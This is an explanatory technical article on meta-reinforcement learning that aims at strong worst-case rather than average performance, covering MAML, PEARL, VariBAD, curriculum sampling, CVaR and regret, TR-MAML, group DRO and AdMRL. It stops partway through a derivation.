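# Finding hard tasks and optimising worst-case return in meta-reinforcement learning

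## Meta-reinforcement learning, hard tasks and ways to define the worst case

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the return, which is the total reward over a run. Researchers usually formalise such a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. They call one run of the agent a rollout and mostly measure the amount of training in rollouts. Learning a single new problem can take millions of interactions, and an ordinary agent starts the next one from scratch.

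Meta-reinforcement learning spreads the effort of training over a family of related problems. Each problem is a task, a Markov decision process that differs from the others in its rewards or dynamics. A common example is Ant-Velocity, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to run at a target speed. Each target speed is a separate task. The robot isn't told the target and has to infer it from its reward, which grows as its speed nears the target. The designer chooses a task distribution, which gives the probability of each task, and the agent practises on many tasks drawn from it during meta-training. The result is a meta-policy, a policy or set of starting parameters that should reach a good return on a new task after a little experience of it. Learning from that experience is called adaptation.

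Standard methods maximise the average return over the task distribution, which can hide poor returns on some tasks. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cooling-control product in which each client's system is a task. If a tenth of the clients get poor results, other buyers may stay away however good the average is. The designer also cannot plan around the bad cases, because nobody knows in advance which task the agent will meet.

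### How MAML, PEARL and VariBAD adapt

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, leaves adaptation to ordinary gradient descent and puts all the meta-learning into the starting point. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, search for initial parameters $\theta$ from which one gradient step, or a few, gives a good policy on whatever task has come up. In meta-training the current policy first runs $K$ rollouts in each task of a batch. Those rollouts give an estimate of the gradient of the task's loss $L_i$, the negative of the expected return, and one step along it produces parameters fitted to that task:

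$$\theta_i' = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta).$$

The adapted policy then runs fresh rollouts in the same task, and an outer update moves the starting point so as to lower the loss of the adapted policies, summed over the batch:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

Here $\eta$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The outer gradient passes through the inner one, so the computation involves second derivatives. It also requires many rollouts, since each further adaptation step needs new data from the policy that the previous step updated.

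PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL) keeps the policy's weights fixed at test time and changes one of its inputs. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, give the policy a vector $z$ that represents the task. An inference network computes a Gaussian distribution over $z$ from the transitions seen so far (state, action, reward, next state). It multiplies together one Gaussian factor per transition, so their order doesn't matter. To explore, the agent draws one $z$, acts for a whole episode as though that were the true task, then updates the distribution with the new transitions and draws again. The policy can train on old data from a replay buffer, and Rakelly and colleagues report 20 to 100 times better sample efficiency in meta-training than earlier methods. The survey *Meta-Learning and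 Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes PEARL as a landmark and a frequent benchmark.

*VariBAD* (2019) describes a policy that takes the agent's whole belief as input, while PEARL's policy takes a single sample from it. The belief is a probability distribution over tasks, which a recurrent network updates from the history of states, actions and rewards. The aim is Bayes-optimal behaviour, which maximises average return given what the agent does not yet know, so the agent gathers information only when doing so is worth the steps it takes. In a small gridworld with a hidden goal, an agent that samples hypotheses walks to one guessed cell, finds nothing, and tries another in the next episode, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent plans a route past many candidate cells. The VariBAD agent came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in such a gridworld, and from its third rollout it matched the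 return of an agent that knew the goal from the start. The method assumes only that a training distribution is available, and it tailors the belief, and therefore the exploration, to that distribution.

### Exploring inside a task and searching among tasks

"Exploration" refers to two activities here. An agent in an unfamiliar task explores to find out which task it is in. A trainer who wants a robust agent explores the space of tasks to find those on which the current meta-policy does badly. The agent explores both in training and at test time, and has only a few rollouts in which to do it. The trainer's search ends with meta-training, and may take no extra work or a great deal, depending on how the trainer identifies hard tasks.

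An adversarial task is an ordinary member of the task family, with unaltered rewards, that the trainer picks because it exposes a weakness of the current meta-policy. Li, Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, study a different threat, in which an intruder tampers with the reward feedback during meta-training so that the agent learns a meta-policy that adapts badly.

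The agent's exploration tends to fail on the very tasks that the trainer is looking for. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Exploratory Task Clustering* (Chu and Wang, 2023) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which the policy needs an accurate profile of the task to adapt well, but has to gather that profile through its own behaviour. A policy poorly suited to the task will probably collect poor data. For example, a robot might have to find a hidden goal to the south, with a reward only on arrival, after training mostly on goals to the north. A MAML policy spends its $K$ rollouts heading north, receives no reward, and gets an uninformative gradient. A PEARL agent draws its first hypotheses from a prior that reflects the northern goals. A VariBAD agent searches in the order that gives the highest expected return over the training distribution, so it tries the south last, perhaps after the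 episodes have run out. In all of these cases, the robot may be able to walk south but never gets the evidence that it should.

A low return after adaptation may mean that the agent failed to identify the task, that it identified the task but lacked the skill to do it, or that it did as well as any policy could. More practice can help in the first two cases but not in the third.

Training more on rare tasks also changes the agent's prior over tasks. If the VariBAD-style robot gets more southern goals in training, it will look south sooner and so reach some northern goals later. Where tasks are hard to tell apart at the start, this extra training will probably reduce return somewhat on the common ones.

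### What the choice of training tasks does

Work on meta-reinforcement learning before 2020 mostly took the task distribution as given. Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, varied the distribution and left the rest of MAML unchanged. In their simplest test, a point starts at the origin of a plane and must reach a goal, with a reward that depends on its distance from the goal. The standard setup draws each goal coordinate uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and all five random seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers) converged. Three of the five converged with a narrower range of ±0.3, two with ±1.0, and only one with ±2.0, even though that range covers all the goals the agent would face in testing.

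Their remedy, meta-ADR (active domain randomisation), learns which tasks to present. A classifier, called the discriminator, predicts whether a trajectory comes from before or after adaptation. A group of task proposers earns reward for tasks whose post-adaptation trajectories the discriminator can recognise, and a further term pushes the proposers apart so that they do not all propose the same task. Meta-ADR needs no extra rollouts because MAML already collects both kinds of trajectory. It also does not use the tasks' reward functions.

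On the plane, the learned curriculum made training steadier and helped the agent generalise, both within the training range and beyond it. It made little difference on the Ant robots. It also didn't help with negative adaptation, in which the return falls after the adaptation step. On a humanoid running task, Mehta and colleagues found that policies already doing poorly on a task often did even worse after adapting. One possible reason is that the discriminator's score measures how recognisably adaptation changes the agent's behaviour, whether for better or worse. If the agent fails at a task in the same way before and after adapting, its two sets of trajectories look alike and the proposers get little reward for that task, even though a trainer who cares about the worst case would want to prioritise it.

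In *Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling*, Matsumoto, Matsuba and Kujirai (2022) found that with uniform task sampling on Ant-Velocity, returns were highest near a target speed of zero, where the robot only has to stand still. Learning curves kept rising only for the easiest targets. The robot did better on slow targets outside the training range than on fast targets inside it. They call this overfitting to easy tasks and note that PEARL also keeps some of the bias.

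Their method, RMRL-GTS (GTS stands for guided task sampling), adds two rules to MAML. The first divides the range of target speeds into easy, middle and difficult regions, withholds the difficult region for the first half of training, and then adds it in steps. The second samples tasks with poor scores more often, drawing each task with probability proportional to one minus its normalised score and giving recent scores more weight. The table gives the results after 1,000 training epochs on Ant-Velocity and on HalfCheetah-Velocity, the same problem for a two-legged robot. Training used target speeds from 0 to 3. The scores at single targets are the highest score minus the reported gaps.

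| | Ant, guided sampling | Ant, MAML | HalfCheetah, guided sampling | HalfCheetah, MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on any target | 71.7 | 87.4 | 73.5 | 85.2 |
| Mean, targets 0 to 3 | 44.1 | 44.5 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| Variance, targets 0 to 3 | 354 | 1,169 | 195 | 748 |
| Score at target 0 | 22.0 | 26.8 | 13.0 | 49.4 |
| Score at target 3 | 2.6 | −28.2 | 27.9 | −27.9 |
| Mean, targets 0 to 5 | −15.3 | −33.8 | −6.1 | −27.5 |

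Within the training range, the average return hardly changed on the Ant and fell by about three points on HalfCheetah. Returns rose at the fastest target speeds and fell at some of the slower ones. The losses on HalfCheetah were large. Its return fell by 36 points at a target speed of 0 and by 17 at a target of 2, while it rose by 56 at a target of 3. All of these figures are averages over five seeds.

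Neither rule was enough on its own. Widening the range in steps, with random sampling inside it, gave about the same scores as MAML. Favouring low-scoring tasks across the whole range from the start gave lower scores than the combination on most targets. A robot that cannot yet walk presumably learns little from a task that requires it to sprint, so any method that simply picks the hardest task it can find may have the same problem. The guided scheme also requires the trainer to describe the tasks with one or two numbers and rank them by difficulty, which will not be possible for many task families.

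Matsumoto and colleagues also repeated the test on the plane, using the same public code as Mehta and colleagues, and found only a small bias where the earlier paper had reported a large one. The seed counts above therefore deserve some caution. The bias towards slow targets on Ant-Velocity is better supported, since both groups saw it.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied how the coverage of training goals affects adaptation in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, which first appeared in November 2025. They placed all goals on a circle of radius 0.9 around the starting point, tested on goals from the whole circle, and varied only the training goals. An agent trained on evenly spread goals adapted easily to any target. When the training goals left out part of the circle, the policy overfitted to the part it had seen. When they covered the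 circle but heavily favoured some directions, the agent struggled in the directions it had rarely practised. Zhang and colleagues reported these results as training curves and a short description, without a table of returns, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

Uniform sampling works better here than in the velocity results because every goal on the circle is equally far from the start. The goals are therefore about equally hard, and equal practice gives roughly equal skill. On Ant-Velocity, difficulty increases with target speed, so equal practice leads to much worse performance on the fast targets. Uniform sampling is a sensible default when tasks are equally hard, but the designer of a task family seldom knows beforehand whether they are.

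### Mean return, worst-case return, CVaR and regret

Comparing the robustness of meta-policies requires a numerical measure. Let $\tau$ be a task from the distribution $D$, and let $V_\tau(\theta)$ be the expected return of the meta-policy $\theta$ on that task. Papers differ in which rollouts they count toward this return. Greenberg and colleagues average over all of the agent's episodes in the task, including the early ones when it is still exploring, whereas Chu and Wang reserve one episode for exploration and count only those after it. A task whose goal is slow to find but easy to reach will therefore look harder in Greenberg and colleagues' results than in Chu and Wang's.

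The standard objective is the mean return,

$$J_{\text{mean}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\big[V_\tau(\theta)\big].$$

The worst-case return is the return on the task where it is lowest,

$$J_{\min}(\theta) = \min_\tau V_\tau(\theta).$$

Between the two lies conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, a measure that banking regulators also use. It is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks,

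$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\big[V_\tau(\theta) \,\big|\, V_\tau(\theta) \le q_\alpha\big],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the return below which that fraction of tasks falls. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the minimum. The average within each task comes first, so the tail consists of hard tasks and leaves out the odd unlucky rollout on an easy one, a distinction that also matters for the gradients of this objective. Papers that work with losses often state the complement, so that "CVaR 0.9" and "the worst 10%" can mean the same thing.

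Regret, or the sub-optimality gap, compares the agent with what was possible. If $V_\tau^*$ is the best achievable return on a task, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\tau(\theta) = V_\tau^* - V_\tau(\theta),$$

and a robust meta-policy is one whose largest regret over tasks is small. The definition leaves open who achieves the best return. If it is an agent that knows the task from the start, even a Bayes-optimal learner has some regret, because it must spend steps on finding out.

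Six equally likely tasks and two policies show how far these measures can disagree.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of policy A | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| Return of policy B | 80 | 78 | 75 | 72 | 60 | 5 |
| Best achievable return | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 65 | 5 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 55 | 0 |
| Regret of B | 20 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

Policy A has the higher mean, 64.2 against 61.7, and the minimum is 5 for both. The average over the worst third of tasks, here two tasks, is 7.5 for A and 32.5 for B, and the largest regret is 55 for A and 22 for B. Most people would call B the more robust policy, but the minimum doesn't distinguish them because no policy gets more than 5 on task 6. A trainer who always practised on the task with the lowest return would spend all the training on task 6 and none on task 5, where A's regret is 55. Greenberg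 and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where some treatments have fatal outcomes that no policy can avoid, so maximising the minimum may achieve nothing.

CVaR only reduces the problem. Task 6 still makes up half of the worst third of tasks, and CVaR over the worst sixth is the minimum again, so the fraction has to be larger than the share of hopeless tasks. Regret excludes task 6 altogether, but B's largest regret is on task 2, where its return of 78 is its second best. Minimising the largest regret would therefore train B further on a task it already does tolerably well. Whether that counts as robustness depends on whether the designer wants to prevent low returns or returns far below what was possible.

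A small distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training and test task distributions, can also erase A's lead in the mean. If task 5 made up 21% of the test tasks instead of a sixth, and the other five shared the rest equally, B would have the higher mean. CVaR is exactly the lowest mean that can result when the test distribution multiplies each task's training probability by at most $1/\alpha$. For the worst third, $\alpha = 1/3$, so each task's probability can rise from a sixth to at most one half. Putting half the weight on task 5 and half on task 6 gives A's CVaR of 7.5. With no cap, the lowest possible mean is the minimum return over tasks. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore amounts to guessing how far the test distribution will differ from the training distribution.

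The measures also differ in the information they require. Random rollouts are enough to estimate the mean. The minimum and CVaR require the returns of individual tasks, and noisy estimates from a few rollouts can put the wrong tasks in the tail. Regret also requires the best achievable return on each task, which is unknown for most tasks of practical interest.

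## Putting more weight on the worst training task (TR-MAML, 2020)

MAML's outer update adds up the losses of the tasks in each batch, so a rare task has little influence on the starting parameters even if the model does very badly on it. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, replaced the average over training tasks with the maximum. As far as they knew, this minimax version of MAML, called TR-MAML, was the first offline meta-learning method to minimise the worst loss over tasks. They tested it only on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, not on reinforcement learning.

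Let $F_i(\theta)$ be the loss on task $i$ after one gradient step of adaptation from the starting parameters $\theta$. With $n$ training tasks, TR-MAML solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{p \in \Delta_n} \sum_{i=1}^n p_i F_i(\theta),$$

where $p_i$ is the weight on task $i$ and $\Delta_n$ is the set of all non-negative weights that add up to one. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the maximum over $p$ is just the highest loss on any task. Take three tasks with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Equal weights give 0.5. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the first task to the third adds 0.07, and further shifts towards the third task keep adding to the total until it has all the weight and the total is 0.9.

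Weighting the tasks lets gradient steps move emphasis between them gradually, instead of jumping from one task to another. Each choice of weights is also a possible test distribution over the training tasks, so lowering the worst task's loss guards against any change in how often those tasks appear at test time.

### One iteration with three tasks

Each iteration draws a batch of tasks uniformly, whatever their frequency in the data. For each one, the algorithm takes MAML's inner gradient step on a few examples, then computes the loss of the adapted parameters on fresh examples from the same problem. The outer update moves the starting parameters so as to lower these losses, with each task's gradient multiplied by its current weight. The algorithm then raises the weight of each sampled task by a step size times its loss. (Both updates include a factor that makes up for the tasks left out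 of the batch.)

The raised weights add up to more than one, so a projection replaces them with the nearest valid set. It subtracts the same amount from every weight, and if that would make some of them negative, it sets those to zero and adjusts the rest. Here is one iteration with made-up losses, a step size of 0.5 and all three tasks in the batch:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
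| Current weight | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Loss after adaptation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Weight plus half the loss | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Weight after projection | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The parameter update in this iteration uses the old weights, and the next one uses the new weights. If the losses in the next iteration are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the weights move to 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75. Task 3 keeps gaining weight until its loss drops below the average of the three. In practice the weights change much more slowly. Collins and colleagues used a step size of 0.0001 or 0.0002 for their regression tests, over 70,000 iterations.

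The extra arithmetic takes little time compared with computing MAML's second derivatives, and the paper reports no significant difference in running time. Because it samples tasks uniformly, the algorithm keeps evaluating tasks whose weight is zero, which it needs to do to detect when they get worse. This adds little work with labelled data, but in reinforcement learning it would require rollouts that contribute nothing to the parameter update.

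### What the proofs cover

The stronger convergence result applies when every post-adaptation loss $F_i$ is convex in $\theta$, so any local minimum is global. It also assumes bounded losses, limits on their slope and curvature, and parameters confined to a ball. The result bounds the duality gap, which is the worst-task loss of the returned parameters minus the lowest weighted loss that any parameters could reach under the returned weights. The gap is zero only at an optimal solution. After $T$ iterations, the expected gap is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so reducing it to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations, the best possible rate for problems of this kind. The constant grows with the number of tasks. With a fixed batch size and many tasks, doubling the number of tasks roughly quadruples the number of iterations the bound requires.

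Neural network losses are not convex, and even a convex task loss may not stay convex after an adaptation step. For the nonconvex case, Collins and colleagues add smoothness assumptions and prove a weaker result. The algorithm reaches a point where the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is at most $\epsilon$ and the task weights come within $\delta$ of the worst case, after on the order of $\max(1/\epsilon^5, 1/\delta^5)$ gradient evaluations. Halving both tolerances therefore multiplies the number of evaluations by 32, compared with 4 in the convex case. One referee, in NeurIPS's reviews of *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020), called these rates far from practical. The theorem also covers plain gradient steps and a randomly chosen iterate, whereas the experiments used the Adam optimiser for $\theta$ and, at least for Omniglot, evaluated the latest model.

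The generalisation bound concerns a new task that is a mixture of the training tasks, with proportions $a_i$. Write $\hat F_i$ for the average loss on the $m_i$ example problems available for task $i$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails), the optimal parameters $\theta^*$ satisfy

$$F_{\text{new}}(\theta^*) \le \max_i \hat F_i(\theta^*) + \sum_i a_i \left( 2R_i + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{2m_i}} \right),$$

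where $B$ bounds the loss and $R_i$ is a Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of models could fit random noise. Collins and colleagues do not work out $R_i$ for any model, so the bound gives no number.

Restricting the bound to mixtures excludes most of the new tasks a designer would care about. For example, a mixture of "run at speed 1" and "run at speed 3" has a target speed that is sometimes 1 and sometimes 3. Running at speed 2 is not such a mixture, so the bound does not apply to it.

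### Experiments on curves, characters and photographs

In the regression test, a model fits a sine curve from 5 or 10 points. Curves with a larger amplitude are harder, partly because a poor fit produces a larger squared error. Collins and colleagues divided the amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 into 490 narrow bands and treated each band as a task. Meta-training used 95 easy bands, with amplitudes up to 1.05, and the 5 hardest, above 4.95. Testing used all 490 bands, including the 390 in between, which the generalisation bound does not cover.

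Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and each alphabet is a task. In each problem, the model must tell apart several characters from one alphabet after seeing one or a few examples of each. Meta-training used 25 alphabets and testing used 20 others. Mini-ImageNet is a set of photographs in 100 classes, which the researchers grouped at random into eight training tasks and four test tasks. The table gives results on the test tasks, as squared error for the curves (lower is better) and accuracy for the rest.

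| Test | Mean, MAML | Mean, TR-MAML | Worst task, MAML | Worst task, TR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curves, 5 points | 1.02 | 1.09 | 3.89 | 2.82 |
| Sine curves, 10 points | 0.66 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 1.68 |
| Omniglot, 5 characters, 1 example | 93.5% | 93.1% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| Omniglot, 20 characters, 1 example | 67.6% | 74.3% | 49.7% | 58.4% |
| Omniglot, 20 characters, 5 examples | 80.0% | 87.6% | 67.9% | 78.2% |
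| mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example | 46.6% | 48.5% | 44.7% | 45.9% |

On the sine curves, the worst error fell by about 28% with 5 data points and 35% with 10, while the mean error rose by 7% and 17%, so some of the other tasks must have got worse. On mini-ImageNet, the gain on the worst new task is small enough to be noise over three runs. But on the training tasks, the worst accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.7%, while the mean fell from 70.1% to 63.2%.

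Whether TR-MAML raises or lowers average accuracy depends on whether one averages over alphabets or over problems. On the Omniglot training alphabets, with 20 characters and one example of each, accuracy averaged over problems fell from 99.2% with MAML to 92.2% with TR-MAML. Averaged over alphabets, it rose from 76.5% to 90.0%, and on the worst alphabet it rose from 33.9% to 82.4%. Large alphabets supply far more problems than small ones, and MAML drew problems from each alphabet in proportion to the number it supplies.

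TR-MAML drew every alphabet equally often, so some of its advantage on Omniglot may come from equal sampling rather than from the weights. A NeurIPS referee suggested comparing it with a model trained on the plain average over tasks, which would have separated the two effects, but the published paper doesn't include that comparison. The sine-curve result doesn't have this problem because both methods sampled the amplitudes the same way.

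*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) also found a gain on the worst task, again in supervised learning. It applied the worst-case objective to a conditional neural process, which adapts by encoding the examples instead of taking gradient steps. On sine curves with 5 points, the worst error fell from 2.71 to 1.51 and the mean error rose from 0.09 to 0.10.

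### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst expected loss over a set of possible test distributions. In group DRO, the set is all mixtures of predefined groups of data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used group DRO to train image and language classifiers. Only 56 of the 4,795 bird pictures in one of its datasets show waterbirds against a land background, so a classifier can score well on average by relying on the background.

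Group DRO has the same objective as TR-MAML, with groups in place of tasks and the loss of a fixed model in place of the loss after adaptation. But it updates the weights differently, multiplying each one by the exponential of the step size times the loss, then rescaling them to add up to one. With the three tasks above, it would move the weights from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.47, a smaller change than TR-MAML's. It also never sets a weight exactly to zero. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked only the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings.

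They also ran the equal-sampling comparison that is missing for TR-MAML:

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on both image datasets but none of it on the sentence pairs, where some groups are harder to fit than others. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than that of ordinary training.

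These gains depended on regularisation, which limits how closely the model fits its training data. A large network can fit every group almost perfectly, and then changing the weights on the groups has little effect. Without extra regularisation, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of faces. Meta-learning on a small, fixed set of tasks could have the same problem.

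Group DRO has since served as a comparison for robust meta-learning methods. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) combined Group DRO's exponential weighting with MAML. On the sine curves, this combination had a worst error of 3.57 with 5 points and 1.90 with 10, between the MAML and TR-MAML results in the table above. Its mean error was lower than that of either method. The paper's own method, which uses CVaR as a less extreme objective than the worst case, beat TR-MAML on mini-ImageNet even on the worst training task, at 63.4% against 60.7%. The TR-MAML figures appear to be reused from the original TR-MAML paper, so small differences between the methods are not very reliable.

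### Unsolvable tasks and continuous task families

If the loss on task 3 stays near 0.9 whatever the parameters, its weight climbs to one and it takes up all the training, like the hopeless task in the earlier comparison of policies A and B. If the loss can be reduced slightly, the algorithm reduces it at the expense of tasks 1 and 2, whose losses can rise almost to 0.9 before either regains any weight. A NeurIPS referee called the objective brittle for this reason and pointed out that ordinary differences in difficulty are enough to cause problems. Collins and colleagues accept that outlying tasks can lower average performance.

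*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example with two data sources, one noise-free and the other a fair coin flip. The model with the lowest worst-case loss had a largest regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the model that minimises the largest regret.

TR-MAML also needs a finite list of tasks, short enough for each to be sampled regularly. Choosing 5 of Omniglot's 1,200 training characters gives about 20 trillion combinations, so the experiments treat whole alphabets as tasks. The maximum then applies to the average within each alphabet, which can hide a very hard problem in an otherwise easy group. Narrower groups expose such problems but leave less data for each weight.

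If tasks differ only in the robot's target speed, a designer could divide the range of speeds into 30 bands and give each a weight. If mass, friction, motor strength, leg length and slope all vary, ten bands for each would make 100,000 tasks. With a batch of 25 tasks, the algorithm would sample each one about once every 4,000 iterations, so most of the weights would be badly out of date.

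## Searching for the worst task by gradient ascent (AdMRL, 2020)

PEARL also does badly on fast targets. In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021) trained it on a version of the Ant problem where each task is a two-dimensional target velocity, with both components between −3 and 3. They drew the training tasks uniformly from this whole range. PEARL's regret, the best achievable return minus its return after adaptation, was small for slow targets and larger for fast ones.

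The returns showed the same pattern. The map does not show whether PEARL misjudged the fast targets or lacked the skill to run at those speeds.

Lin and colleagues' method, AdMRL, uses gradient ascent on the task parameters to search for the task with the largest regret. It therefore doesn't need TR-MAML's finite list of tasks, and an extra task parameter adds only one dimension to the search.

### A shared dynamics model and a known reward

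AdMRL assumes that all tasks have the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. A vector $\psi$ describes each task, for example by its target velocity, and the designer fixes the set $\Psi$ of allowed vectors. The trainer knows the formula for the reward $r_\psi(s,a)$, which must be differentiable in $\psi$. The agent also receives the reward function at test time. This differs greatly from the usual setting, where the agent has to infer the task.

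Because all tasks share the same dynamics, the agent can reuse its dynamics model from one task to the next. The model is a neural network with parameters $\phi$ that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Given a new reward function, the agent trains a policy on rollouts simulated by the model, which takes computing time but no real experience. Lin and colleagues call this zero-shot adaptation.

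Let $\eta^*(\theta,\psi)$ be the real return on task $\psi$ of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat\eta_\phi(\theta,\psi)$ its return according to the model. The planned policy $\hat\theta$ is the one with the highest return in the model. Its regret in the real environment is

$$L(\phi,\psi) = \max_\theta \eta^*(\theta,\psi) - \eta^*(\hat\theta,\psi),$$

and AdMRL looks for the model whose largest regret is smallest:

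$$\min_\phi \max_{\psi \in \Psi} L(\phi,\psi).$$

If planning always finds the best policy in the model, a perfect model gives zero regret on every task. TR-MAML has no such common solution, because starting parameters that suit one task may not suit another. AdMRL's tasks compete for real data and network capacity, but they all benefit from accurate predictions.

### One iteration

Each iteration works on a single task and has three steps.

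1. **Plan in the model.** The agent starts from a random policy and trains it in the current model on task $\psi$, which gives $\hat\theta$.
2. **Practise in the real environment.** The agent runs its policy, adds the new transitions to the data from all earlier tasks, refits the model and trains the policy further inside it. It normally does this three times. The procedure is an existing model-based algorithm called SLBO (stochastic lower bound optimisation), and it ends with an improved policy $\theta^*$.
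3. **Move the task.** The trainer estimates how regret changes with $\psi$ and takes a step uphill, $\psi \leftarrow \Pi_\Psi(\psi + \alpha\, \partial L/\partial\psi)$. Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\Psi$ replaces any point outside $\Psi$ with the nearest point inside.

The model is still untrained at the first task, so that task has no planning step and the trainer picks the second task at random too. Lin and colleagues used 10 or 20 training tasks in all, so the trainer chose 8 or 18 of them by gradient ascent.

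One gradient ascent step per task generally won't reach the worst task for the current model. The search is also local, so it can move toward a local maximum of regret and miss a higher one elsewhere. Lin and colleagues do not prove that alternating between model and task updates converges.

AdMRL also approximates the best achievable return, which the trainer doesn't know, with the return of the policy $\theta^*$. Its regret estimate therefore measures how much the agent improved by practising. If the agent fails in the same way before and after practice, the estimated regret is close to zero even though the true regret may be large. Meta-ADR's discriminator had a similar limitation.

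### The gradient of regret

When the task changes slightly, the best achievable return changes, and so does the return of the planned policy. The gradient of regret is the difference between these two changes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi} = \left.\frac{\partial \eta^*}{\partial \psi}\right|_{\theta^*} - \left( \frac{\partial \hat\theta^\top}{\partial \psi} \left.\frac{\partial \eta^*}{\partial \theta}\right|_{\hat\theta} + \left.\frac{\partial \eta^*}{\partial \psi}\right|_{\hat\theta} \right).$$

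The term before the minus sign covers the best achievable return. The best policy also changes with the task, but the formula doesn't need a term for this because, at a maximum, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the return.

The bracket has two parts because changing the task changes the planned policy's return in two ways. The same behaviour earns different rewards, which gives the last term. The agent would also plan a different policy, which gives the product. This product does not vanish, because $\hat\theta$ is the best policy in the model but usually not in the real environment.

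In a made-up example, a robot's only control is its throttle setting $\theta$. Its real speed equals $\theta$, but the model predicts a speed of $1.25\,\theta$. The return is minus the squared difference between the speed and the target $\psi$. For a target of 2, the agent plans a throttle of 1.6, which gives a real speed of 1.6 and a regret of 0.16.

| Quantity at a target of 2 | Value |
|---|---|
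| Change in the best achievable return, per unit of target | 0 |
| Change in the planned policy's return if its throttle stays fixed, per unit of target | −0.8 |
| Change in the planned throttle, per unit of target | 0.8 |
| Change in the real return, per unit of throttle | 0.8 |
| Gradient of regret | 0 − (0.8 × 0.8 − 0.8) = 0.16 |

The gradient is positive, so regret grows with the target speed. With a step size of 4, the value Lin and colleagues used for the Ant, the next target is 2.64. The agent collects real data at each target and corrects the model. Without that correction, another step would take the target to about 3.48, which projection would reduce to 3 if that were the upper limit. In this example, a single correction would fix the predictions at every speed. But a legged robot moves differently at different speeds, so data from slow running may leave large errors in the predictions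 for fast running.

**Changes in the reward.** For any fixed policy, the derivative of the return with respect to the task is

$$\frac{\partial \eta^*}{\partial \psi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \frac{\partial r_\psi(s_t,a_t)}{\partial \psi}\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one that gives later rewards less weight. The trainer takes recorded rollouts and calculates how each reward would change if the target moved. This only works because the dynamics don't depend on $\psi$. If $\psi$ were the robot's mass, a change in $\psi$ would alter the movements themselves, and the old recordings would no longer be enough.

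The factor $\partial\eta^*/\partial\theta$, which measures how the real return changes with the policy, is the ordinary policy gradient. The trainer estimates it from rollouts of $\hat\theta$ by weighting each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average action in that state.

**Changes in the planned policy.** The remaining factor, $\partial\hat\theta/\partial\psi$, is the hard one. Planning consists of hundreds of policy updates, and differentiating through all of them would take a great deal of computation. Lin and colleagues avoid this with the implicit function theorem, which uses only a property of the end point. At the planned policy, the gradient of the model's return with respect to $\theta$ is zero. After a small change $\Delta\psi$ in the task, the new planned policy $\hat\theta + \Delta\theta$ must satisfy the same condition,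 so to first order

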